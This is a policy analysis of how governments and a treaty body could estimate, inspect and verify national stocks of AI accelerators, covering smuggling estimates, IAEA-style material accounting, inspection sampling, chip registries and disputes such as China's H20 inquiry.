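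A newer, higher estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which claimed in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis tracks the production and destinations of accelerators, but it did not publish the number or types of chips. Tom's Hardware calculates that 1.5 gigawatts would be about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each. The B200s would have more computing power, about 3.5 million H100e compared with 2.1 million for the H200s. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment, which roughly doubles a data centre's power use, the chip counts and H100e totals would fall by about half.

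The research group C4ADS used public documents and trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. That would buy only about 300 accelerators at $45,000 each.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ADS, reported by Diario TI | 2023–2025 | $13.4 million of shipments | None given | Traces shipments in public records |
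| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | Combines market listings and press reports |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million | Averages estimates of diversion and resale |
| SemiAnalysis, reported by Tom's Hardware | "Recent years", to November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | None given | Models production and destinations |

These figures cover different periods and units, so they can't be compared directly. C4ADS's total is a minimum based on public records, while the others are meant to include undocumented shipments as well. Epoch AI's estimate is the most useful for an inventory because its assumptions are published, so a reader who disagrees with the detection rate can change it.

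### What Western sales records leave out

Even complete sales records from Nvidia and AMD would omit several groups of accelerators. Google designs its own TPU chips, and the chip company Broadcom arranges their production. Google doesn't publish how many it gets, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's financial statements and divides it by a price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It calculates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Google can move these chips between its data centres in different countries without selling them, so an inventory would need Google's asset registers. Amazon's Trainium chips present the same problem, and Epoch AI is least confident in its estimates of those.

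Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon also design accelerators. Western sales records don't include either company's chips, although Western or Taiwanese suppliers may have records of some components. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for figures on Huawei's output, while Cambricon publishes the total number of units it makes and sells across all its products.

Epoch AI's data exclude older chips because they begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers. An AMD accelerator from 2023 could be running in Malaysia today without appearing in the total. Epoch AI also leaves out smaller designers, unsold stock and gaming GPUs, some of which people use for AI. These omissions probably have little effect on estimates of the world's computing power, but they could matter for a small country whose universities bought mostly older or cheaper chips.

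Rented accelerators need to be treated differently, because renting changes who uses them but not where they are. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their computing power from data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, but it has since changed its model, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese companies are renting less. Rented clusters that could train the most advanced models have about 1.2 million H100e. About 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, and so belongs in Malaysia's inventory.

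### Countries that import everything

The method works best for a country that imports all its accelerators. Each lawful import has a foreign seller with its own reasons to keep the invoice, and the importing country's government can't alter the seller's copy. An auditor can compare the seller's shipment records with the country's import entries and then with the data centres' asset registers. If all three list the same serial numbers, someone would have had to falsify records at several companies to add a machine to the count or remove one.

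The main weakness is that records can miss departures, particularly in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore that re-export many servers. Auditors could find some of the missing departures by comparing serial numbers with neighbouring countries' inventories. If enough countries took part, auditors could also compare the sum of all national stocks with the designers' total production, minus retirements and goods in transit. A shortfall would show that some machines were unaccounted for, but would not locate them.

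For such a country, the book inventory could probably show whether it had 50,000 or 500,000 accelerators, and whether the number had doubled in a year. The invented country's true stock was between 12% below and 5% above its book inventory. That is accurate enough to plan electricity supplies or compare the country with its neighbours, but not to rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

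The United States is closer to this group than its chip industry suggests. American companies design most of the world's accelerators, but factories in Taiwan make many of the chips, so the finished products have foreign production and customs records. The largest American owners design some of their own chips, so their asset registers matter more than sales invoices.

### Countries that make their own accelerators

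A chip that a Chinese company designs, makes and installs in China may never cross a border or appear in a foreign company's sales records. The arrivals term then depends on the factory's production records, which the government being checked may be able to control.

Outside estimates of this production vary widely. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, according to David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the two figures differ by roughly 245,000 H100e. That is equivalent to more than 24 hidden clusters of 10,000 H100s each, and it covers only one company's production for one year.

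Auditors can check production against the supply of components. Every advanced accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, for example, so a factory can't finish more chips than its memory supply allows. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the components its chip estimates would require with other evidence of supply. This check can expose an impossible claim, but it gives only a maximum for production. A company might have stockpiled memory in an earlier year, used more of it per chip, or thrown away many faulty chips.

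Another approach is to look for data centres instead of chips. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers large clusters around the world, but a Federal Reserve (2026) note treats Epoch AI's figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only some of the country's systems. Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips because secret data centres may be hard to detect and companies may increasingly be able to train one model across several small sites.

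China has both problems, because it makes accelerators and also receives many smuggled ones. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the estimated range for smuggling gives a total between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Unrecorded arrivals could therefore equal 24% to 133% of the recorded total, compared with at most 6% in the invented country.

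ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks its supply estimate of about 2.7 million H100e, including rented chips abroad, against an estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies need, which is 2.8 million. The demand estimate starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100e for running and training models, then assumes that only 20% of the country's total stock is working at any moment. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the demand estimate between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the close match with the supply estimate may therefore be a coincidence.

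For a country that produces accelerators, better sales records would narrow this range only slightly. Inspectors would also need to count chips as they left the factory, as Scher and Thiergart propose, but that count would miss accelerators made before the inspectors arrived.

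## How inspectors could check the records by counting

Inspectors can check a book inventory by counting the machines at the data centres and warehouses where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites since 1962, and much of its method for comparing records with material would work for accelerators.

### Comparing the book and physical inventories

In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) calls the difference between the book and physical inventories "material unaccounted for", or MUF. Inspectors calculate it for a defined area, such as one building, over the period between two counts:

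MUF = (opening count + arrivals − departures) − closing count

Suppose the Johor data centre had 800 accelerators at the last count. Its records since then list 160 arrivals and 24 departures, including retirements, so the book inventory is 936. If inspectors find 920, the MUF is 16 accelerators, or two servers.

A plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid normally has some MUF, because every measurement has an error. For plants that reprocess plutonium, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1%. But for items that can be counted, MUF should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result. Accelerators are countable and have serial numbers, so the inspectors in Johor can find out which 16 are missing and look up the history of each one.

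The simplest explanation is a clerical error, such as entering one delivery of two servers twice, in which case the same serial numbers will appear in both entries. The servers could also still be in transit, if the seller recorded them when they left its warehouse. The IAEA matches shipments of nuclear material with receipts and sends countries the results twice a year. An inspector could do the same with servers, and should be suspicious of any truck delivery still in transit after three months.

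The count can also differ from the register if technicians sent failed units away without recording it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the Johor data centre would replace about four a year. But people in China's repair industry told Reuters that a GPU generally needs a repair every two to five years, or roughly 190 to 470 repairs a year in Johor. Because these rates differ so much, inspectors should ask for the repair papers for each missing unit instead of allowing for a typical number of failures.

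If none of these explanations fits, someone may have diverted the servers. MUF can also be negative, which means inspectors found more machines than the records list. The extra machines may have arrived without paperwork.

A MUF of zero does not prove that the machines are genuine, because someone could replace a server with a replica and leave the books unchanged. The IAEA's glossary describes the same trick with containers of nuclear material, and says that inspectors can detect it only by measuring the contents. It distinguishes three sizes of defect. A replica server would be a "gross defect", because all or most of the declared material is missing. A server with four of its eight accelerators removed would be a "partial defect", and a 72-GPU rack with one GPU missing would be a "bias defect". An inspector who counted only servers and racks would miss all three.

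### How many machines to check

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every machine closely, so they examine a random sample. Suppose they have a list of N servers, of which D are false, and they choose n to check. C(N, n) is the number of different samples they could choose, all equally likely. C(N − D, n) of those samples contain only genuine servers. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every false server, so:

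chance of finding at least one false server = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

For example, if two of ten servers are false and inspectors check three, there are 120 possible samples, and 56 of them contain only genuine servers. The chance of finding a false one is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

The table applies the formula to 2,107 servers, the number in the Supermicro audit of August 2025.

| Chance of finding at least one false server | Checks needed if 105 are false (5%) | Checks needed if 21 are false (1%) | Checks needed if one is false |
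|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 69 | 1,054 |
| 90% | 45 | 218 | 1,897 |
| 95% | 58 | 279 | 2,002 |

The IAEA uses a simpler formula, n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where β is the highest acceptable chance of missing every false item. It gives 60 and 281 checks instead of 58 and 279. The IAEA commonly aims for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, depending on how thorough it wants to be, so 95% is a demanding target.

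The number of checks depends much more on the share of false machines than on the total. If 1% of the 420,000 accelerators in the invented country were false, inspectors would need about 300 checks, only slightly more than for 2,107 servers with the same share false. Sampling is therefore good at detecting large-scale cheating but can easily miss the loss of a few machines. If 1% of the 2,107 servers were false, inspectors who checked 58 would have only a 45% chance of finding a false one.

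The formula also assumes that every machine on the list is equally likely to be chosen. Inspectors could travel less by checking many machines at a few sites, but they would be more likely to miss false entries concentrated at one site. Suppose the invented country's accelerators are spread evenly over 42 sites, and all 10,000 listed at one site are false. Inspectors who visited ten sites at random would have a 24% chance of choosing the false one, no matter how many machines they checked at each. Choosing about 125 accelerators at random from the national list would give them a 95% chance of finding a false one, but they would have to visit about 40 of the 42 sites.

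### Telling a false server from a real one

All these results assume that an inspector who checks a false server will recognise it. The IAEA distinguishes the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of identifying it as false. If 5% of the 2,107 servers were false and an inspector had only a 50% chance of recognising each false server checked, 58 checks would have about a 77% chance of identifying at least one, instead of 95%.

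A larger sample doesn't help if the check can't distinguish false servers from real ones. In the New York case, where brokers allegedly moved serial-number stickers onto non-working replicas, an inspector could have read every sticker and found nothing wrong. But if 300 of 2,107 servers were such replicas, an inspector who switched on 20 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

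The table ranks five checks from weakest to strongest. The times are rough estimates that assume the server is already installed and a technician is ready to help.

| Check | What it establishes | What could still deceive the inspector | Time per server | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the label | A sticker with the right number is there | A moved or copied sticker | 1 minute | A view of the server |
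| Opening the case | The right number of boards, of the right appearance, are inside | Broken or imitation boards | 15–30 minutes | A technician, and usually a shutdown |
| Powering on | The server works and reports the expected GPUs | Altered software | 10–20 minutes | Power, cooling and a screen |
| Attestation | A genuine GPU's secret key signed the inspector's challenge | A stolen key, or a GPU elsewhere that answers over the network | A few more minutes | Permission to run the inspector's software |
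| Running a known workload | The GPUs have the expected computing power | GPUs elsewhere that do the work over the network | 30–60 minutes | Sole use of the server |

To run a known workload, inspectors would bring a program whose correct answer they already know, as well as how long it takes on, for example, eight H100s. A server with only four working GPUs would take longer than expected. The program would not prove which GPUs did the work, so inspectors should use attestation first. They should disconnect the server from the network for both checks, because otherwise a machine in Johor could pass the task to one in Shenzhen.

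The stronger checks are a greater burden on the data centre. Any tenant using the server would have to stop its work or move it to another machine. The tenant may also object to a government's software running on a server that holds the tenant's data. At 15 minutes each, powering on 58 servers would take one team about two working days, and 279 would take nearly nine.

Inspectors can save time by checking many machines quickly and using slower methods on only a few. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening machines by serial number and confirming the results with attestation. The serial number stickers may be false on every machine, however, so inspectors should choose machines for attestation at random from all the machines, not only from those with suspicious stickers.

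The IAEA uses its most precise methods on only a few items because a thief who takes a little from each item has to take from many, so even a small sample will probably include one of them. Suppose someone wants to steal 840 accelerators from the 2,107 servers. If they replaced 105 whole servers with replicas, inspectors would need to switch on 58 servers to have a 95% chance of finding a replica. If they instead took one accelerator from each of 840 servers, those servers would all still switch on, so inspectors would have to count the accelerators inside each server they checked. But they would need to check only six servers for the same chance of finding an incomplete one.

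Genuine servers also break, so a failed check doesn't prove cheating. If 2% of genuine servers didn't start, inspectors who switched on 58 would have a 69% chance of finding at least one that failed, even if every server in the warehouse were genuine. They could open the failed server and look at its boards, then check another sample if they were still suspicious.

### Boxed servers

Servers in boxes are much harder to check. Workers have to unpack each one, and an eight-GPU server can weigh more than 100 kg. A warehouse may also lack the power and cooling to run it. If inspectors needed an hour for each boxed server, checking 58 servers would take about seven working days and checking 279 would take about seven weeks. An inspector with only one day may well read just the labels on the boxes.

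Inspectors could bring a test bench with its own power supply, or send a few randomly chosen servers to a nearby data centre. They would need to stay with the servers on the way so that nobody could swap a replica for a real machine. They also need a rule for boxes the owner won't let them open, a problem Nvidia's staff had at a Megaspeed site. They should treat each refusal as a failed check rather than choose another box.

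Seals could reduce the work at later inspections. The IAEA puts seals on containers so that its inspectors can see whether anyone has opened them since the last visit. An inspector who had tested a server could seal its box, and the next inspector would only need to examine the seal. Server makers could also seal boxes at the factory, but inspectors would then have to trust their staff. For installed machines, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and set up security cameras to make sure none leave the data centre.

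### Machines that are not on the list

A random sample can include only machines on the list it is drawn from. If a government declares 42 sites and hides a 43rd, inspectors could test every accelerator at the declared sites and learn nothing about the hidden one.

Avellar and Grunewald explain that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because it initially relied on routine inspections of facilities. It later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

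Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that finding hidden data centres is the part of an AI agreement most likely to fail as violations get smaller. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 equivalents, because their cooling equipment is large and unusual for the size of the building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 H100 equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

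Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if someone is, inspectors can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

Ownership records account for more chips than searches for data centres have found. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a broader search could find more. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a census based on chipmakers' records could include most existing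 chips, but it would be very hard to prove that a government had no secret data centres.

Inspectors could partly solve this problem by sampling serial numbers from the sellers' records of shipments to the country instead of from the government's declaration. They would ask the government to produce those accelerators, or evidence that they had left the country or been scrapped. If 10,000 of the 420,000 accelerators that should be in the country were in a secret building, about 125 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The government would then have to explain where it was or bring it out of hiding. This method would not detect accelerators smuggled in without a record, or undeclared ones made in the country.

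### Proposals for sampling chips

Several researchers have proposed random checks of accelerators. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors select chips by unique identifier, and that the data centre then give them access to check for tampering. It recommends short notice and random timing to give operators less opportunity to hide a violation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes random audits of a chip register and argues that auditors need not check every chip, because anyone training an advanced model needs a great many. That is right if the agreement is meant to prevent large training runs, but it is less helpful if the false machines are spread thinly over many sites, since a sample could miss them at any one site.

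Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS choose serial numbers at random from a central register and require the owners to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check each chip and return it, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. BIS could begin with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

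The deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler might get a chip back in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from the wrong place. A smuggler would also have to find one particular chip among thousands at short notice, and do it again for every request. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or a swapped serial number.

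Inspectors could also count by video. An auditor would direct the data centre's staff to a particular rack and ask them to open a server or hold up a code, to show that the video was live. This saves travel, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI could generate a convincing false video, and rate the method less effective than a visit.

### What BIS can inspect now

BIS already visits foreign buyers. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks* explains that export control officers based at US embassies and consulates make these visits before BIS decides on a licence or after the goods have shipped. They can check a shipment even if it did not need a licence. The State Department has a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recommends it as a model for tracking AI hardware.

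The buyer usually knows that the officer is coming, because the embassy, or in some countries the host government, writes to it first. The letter identifies the transactions in question, which helps the buyer find its papers but would also let a dishonest buyer work out which machines to imitate.

BIS can punish a buyer for a failed or incomplete check, without proving wrongdoing, by putting the buyer on its Unverified List. Exporters then find it harder to supply that company. If the host government prevents a check for 60 days after the listing, BIS begins proceedings to add the company to the Entity List.

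An officer inspecting a data centre may not have a good list to check the machines against. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these count past shipments and do not show what a site holds now. Ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory log. One BIS scheme for pre-approved users required data centres to keep logs and report every six months, but according to Holland & Knight, the rule of November 2026 abolished it.

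BIS also has limited money and staff. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, and that money has to cover its work on all controlled goods, not only chips. Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would not fully close the gap between the agency's resources and its duties. In February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that the United States was increasing its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

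It is unclear how many checks on AI servers BIS could make in a year. Inspectors would have to visit about 40 sites to check 125 accelerators in the invented country. If each visit took two days including travel, one team would need about 80 working days, or about a third of a working year, for one round of checks in one country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that physical inspection is possible with existing methods, but that it requires a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

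Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS reserve its own visits for high-risk exports and accredit private auditors to do more of the checking. No such accreditation system exists yet. Sellers or data centres that chose and paid their own auditors could look for lenient ones, as a Supermicro manager allegedly did in 2024. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors and choosing which serial numbers they check.

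## Whether a treaty body could obtain and rely on company records

Inspectors could use sellers' records instead of a government's own list to choose which machines to check, but they would need the sellers to hand those records over. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand them from American exporters. A treaty body could do so only if governments gave it that power. It would also have to decide how far to trust the records for each purpose it wanted to use them for.

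### Leads, cross-checks and the inventory itself

The least demanding use of a company record is as a lead, which is a reason to ask questions. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments watch customs data for sudden surges in imports of AI hardware, and that banks flag unusually large purchases. A lead needs only a rough description of the goods, a quantity or value, a date, a destination and the name of someone to ask.

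Leads can be useful even if most turn out to be wrong. If a treaty body could carry out 200 inquiries a year and 190 had innocent explanations, it would still find ten violations. Wasil and colleagues overstate the case when they write that a surge in imports well beyond the needs of declared facilities "would indicate non-compliance", because the importer might be filling a data centre that opens in six months or planning to re-export the machines. An absence of leads is also weak evidence of compliance, since a country can make its own chips or buy through shell companies.

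A treaty body would need better records to cross-check a government's own declaration. For each accelerator, it would need the serial number, model, delivery date, delivery address and a record of any return to the manufacturer. It would look for accelerators that sellers had shipped to the country but the government had not declared.

This use can tolerate a fair number of false entries. Inspectors looking for 10,000 accelerators hidden among the invented country's 420,000 would sample about 125 of the sellers' entries. If 2% of the entries are wrong for innocent reasons, such as an unrecorded repair, the sample will also produce two or three false alarms, which the government can answer with repair papers. If 10% are wrong, the government would have to explain about a dozen.

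Missing entries do more harm because accelerators left out of the sellers' records can never come up in the sample. If the records omitted 5% of the country's stock, 21,000 accelerators would be missing, enough for two hidden clusters of 10,000 each. A cross-check could rule out one such cluster only if the omissions stayed below about 2.4% of the stock.

The most demanding use of company records is as the inventory itself, with no separate declaration to compare them with. The body would then need the present location, holder and condition of every accelerator, and the total error would have to be smaller than the smallest quantity the treaty restricts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s are about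 0.003% of the invented country's computing power, which equals 532,000 H100s. Company records are far less accurate than that. Nvidia's account of its business with Megaspeed alone reportedly omitted about 50,000 chips.

Avellar and Grunewald are also sceptical of paperwork as evidence of location. They rate the effectiveness of export document checks as "low", because people can forge documents and hide behind complicated company structures. They expect such checks to work only against evaders of low to moderate sophistication. They consider it unworkable to follow every chip on paper, because a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, supply a much larger and more scattered group of resellers.

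### Registries designed for the purpose

Many researchers would therefore create a new registry instead of relying on companies' existing files. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements and marked seven as including a registry of chip locations. The eighth, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), arguably includes one too, because it describes a central database of each chip's owner, transfers, place of use and declared purpose.

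The table compares four of the proposals.

| Proposal | Who reports | When | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Chipmakers, sellers and resellers | At each transfer | An international registry |
| Scher and Thiergart | Owners and data-centre operators | At first registration and at each sale | A central regulator |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chipmakers at first; unclear for later transfers | At manufacture and at each transfer | A new international technical body |
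| The draft treaty | Governments | Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, then at least every 90 days | The treaty's technical body |

The draft treaty has the strictest rules on movement. A government would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved an accelerator, even within the country, and the technical body would have to approve the move. A broken accelerator would count as a working one until the body had certified its destruction.

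Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of a registry as "high", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and think governments could set one up in less than a year. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. Al Ramiah and colleagues think it is feasible to track each chip's chain of custody (the documented series of its holders), despite the difficulty of following millions of small, portable objects a year. They warn that the system could become symbolic without credible checks. These judgements are about whether people could build a registry, and give little indication of whether rival governments would agree to one. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis, but acknowledge that these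 may matter before any technical limit does.

A registry would differ from a billing or repair file mainly in why people would update it. Suppose the Australian cloud company in the Johor example sold its 100 servers second-hand. The designer, the server maker and the distributor would have no reason to change their invoices, because nobody would owe them money for the resale. Under a registry, the law could hold the cloud company responsible for all 800 accelerators until the buyer accepted them in writing. An honest owner would then want to report the sale promptly. A smuggler could still register a sale to a front company, but would have to give that company's name.

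Filling the registry initially would still require commercial records. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so Scher and Thiergart expect new ones to be comparatively easy to track. But millions are already in use, and they know of no central record of where these are. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to find their existing clusters, and its commentary lists distributors' sales records among the tools for doing so. Company files would probably be most useful for compiling this first list and testing what owners declare.

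Sales records would also cover small holdings that the draft treaty's register omits. A server with eight H100s falls below the limit of 16, so its owner would not have to declare it. Someone who bought 1,250 such servers and kept them at separate sites would own 10,000 undeclared H100s. The draft prohibits governments from splitting up clusters to avoid registration, but calls on them only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor smaller sales. Distributors' files might be the only evidence that one buyer was behind many small orders.

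### Trade secrets and customers' names

A complete list of a server maker's customers, with addresses and quantities, would be valuable to its competitors and would reveal how much computing power each AI company was about to gain. Companies might therefore oppose a treaty that required them to disclose it. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

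Companies could submit totals by model, country and quarter instead of individual sales. This would hide most customers, although the totals for a country with only one large buyer would still reveal that buyer. Totals would also make double counting hard to detect, because they would not show whether two companies had reported the same accelerators.

Hashed serial numbers would let a treaty body match individual accelerators without seeing the serial numbers themselves. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length string. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly calculate the text from the string. If the same hash appeared in a server maker's list and in Malaysia's declaration, both would include the same accelerator.

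Simple hashing would offer little secrecy, because serial numbers are short. A 13-digit serial number has 10 trillion possible values, and a computer that hashed 10 billion a second could try them all in about 17 minutes and see which ones matched the submitted hashes. Companies could prevent this by mixing a secret key into every hash and not giving the key to the treaty body. However, everyone who contributed a list would need the same key, so a single leak could expose all the lists. Clerical errors would also be harder to spot, because leaving one digit out of a serial number changes its hash completely.

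Alternatively, inspectors could read the full files at the company's offices and take away only the results. For the Johor order, they could confirm that the server maker's build records matched 100 servers to 800 accelerators, and leave without a copy of the customer's name. The company would control the computers the inspectors used, so it could prepare a false set of files. Inspectors could make this riskier for the company by bringing a few serial numbers from customs entries or another company's records and asking to see the matching files first.

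US exporters file the details of each shipment electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read the filings, but the public cannot. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could give accredited auditors secure access to the filings they need. A treaty body could receive similar access if the exporting country's laws allowed it.

### Duties to disclose and to keep records

A treaty binds governments, so each government would have to pass a law requiring its companies to report. There are precedents. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department issued regulations for American companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting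 substances.

Four governments would have to act to obtain all the company records on the Johor order. The United States could compel the designer and the server maker to hand over their records, but Singapore would have to compel the distributor, Malaysia the data centre and Australia the cloud company. Avellar and Grunewald consider it impractical to trace a foreign company's chips without formal cooperation between governments. Taiwan's factories make most advanced chips, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and has not been able to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the treaty's parties might need a separate arrangement for its companies.

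Countries that import chips might pass such laws to keep their supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met international safeguards. That would put pressure on Malaysia or Australia, but much less on a country that made its own chips. According to the paper, the international agency behind the safeguards would more likely consist of American allies than include China.

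Companies may also destroy old records before a treaty exists, since US law requires them to keep export records for only five years and treaties often take longer than that. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections appeared about 13 years after the agency was founded.

Governments could order companies to preserve these records before agreeing on anything else. Under a treaty, companies could keep each accelerator's record until someone certified that the accelerator had been destroyed, and for a few years afterwards. Storage would cost almost nothing. At one kilobyte per accelerator, records of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would take up about 20 gigabytes.

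### Companies' interest in finding no diversion

A seller that discovers diversion may lose a large customer and may also become liable. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, US law does not hold Nvidia or a server maker responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless the company has "knowledge" of the reseller's plans. BIS prohibits sellers from deliberately avoiding such knowledge, but a company can easily ask fewer questions than it should. A treaty body that received a report of "no diversion" from a seller would need to know how hard the seller had looked.

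The treaty body could reduce this problem by choosing the auditors and the serial numbers to check itself. It could also compare records from companies with different interests. A data centre owner wants to bill for every kilowatt its tenants use, and a lender wants to know exactly which machines it can seize, so neither benefits from the same false entry as the seller. Governments could protect a seller from penalties for a past sale if it promptly reported that the hardware had been diverted and had not taken part in the diversion. The protection would have to exclude sellers that had ignored obvious warning signs, or it would reward them for waiting.

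Employees may disclose information that their company withholds. Wasil and colleagues describe a US programme that pays people who report violations of securities law 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three whistleblowers received $83 million after the investment bank Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement. Similar rewards could appeal to a warehouse worker who was asked to unpack replica servers. They would be less effective if the government itself were cheating, because it could stop employees from contacting anyone abroad. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial solution.

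### One country's companies and the H20 dispute

American companies design most of the world's accelerators, so a treaty that relied on designers' records would depend mostly on American companies. The other parties might suspect those companies of omitting information to help the US government, or of passing information to it. China publicly raised the second suspicion over Nvidia's H20 chip.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia and asked it to explain the "backdoor security risks" of the H20 chip and submit documents. The regulator cited American experts on tracking and remote shutdown, and noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act. It based the summons on China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, according to Export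 Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

Neither statement settles the matter. The regulator cited a proposed law and unnamed experts, but no test of an H20. Nvidia's reply covered access and control but did not mention location, though the company later denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware. China's worry was reasonable even if the H20 had no hidden functions, since American lawmakers openly wanted chips that could report their location. Nvidia also had good reason to object, because it is very hard to prove that a chip has no hidden function.

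China might accept a treaty based on sales records more readily than one based on software, because sales records cannot be used to switch off chips. But the records would help American officials work out where China's accelerators were, and China could not check them for omissions. The United States could not check Huawei's production records for omissions either. It would also have to reveal far more computing power than China would, because American companies own most of the world's accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the two countries would check that each was enforcing the rules at home.

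Keeping copies in more than one country would make the records harder to alter. The seller could report the serial numbers in each shipment to its own government and to the treaty body, and the buyer could confirm them on arrival. Each company could also give the treaty body a hash of its complete sales file each quarter. If inspectors later obtained the file, they could hash it again to check whether it had been changed. The hash would not reveal sales data that was false from the start, but a mismatch with the buyer's list could.

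### Matching declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already requires both the exporting and the importing country to report trade in chemicals it covers. Many of these chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. For those, each member declares how much it imported from and exported to each trading partner within 90 days of the end of each year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, can then compare the exporting country's figures with the importing country's. For the most dangerous chemicals, both countries generally have to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer.

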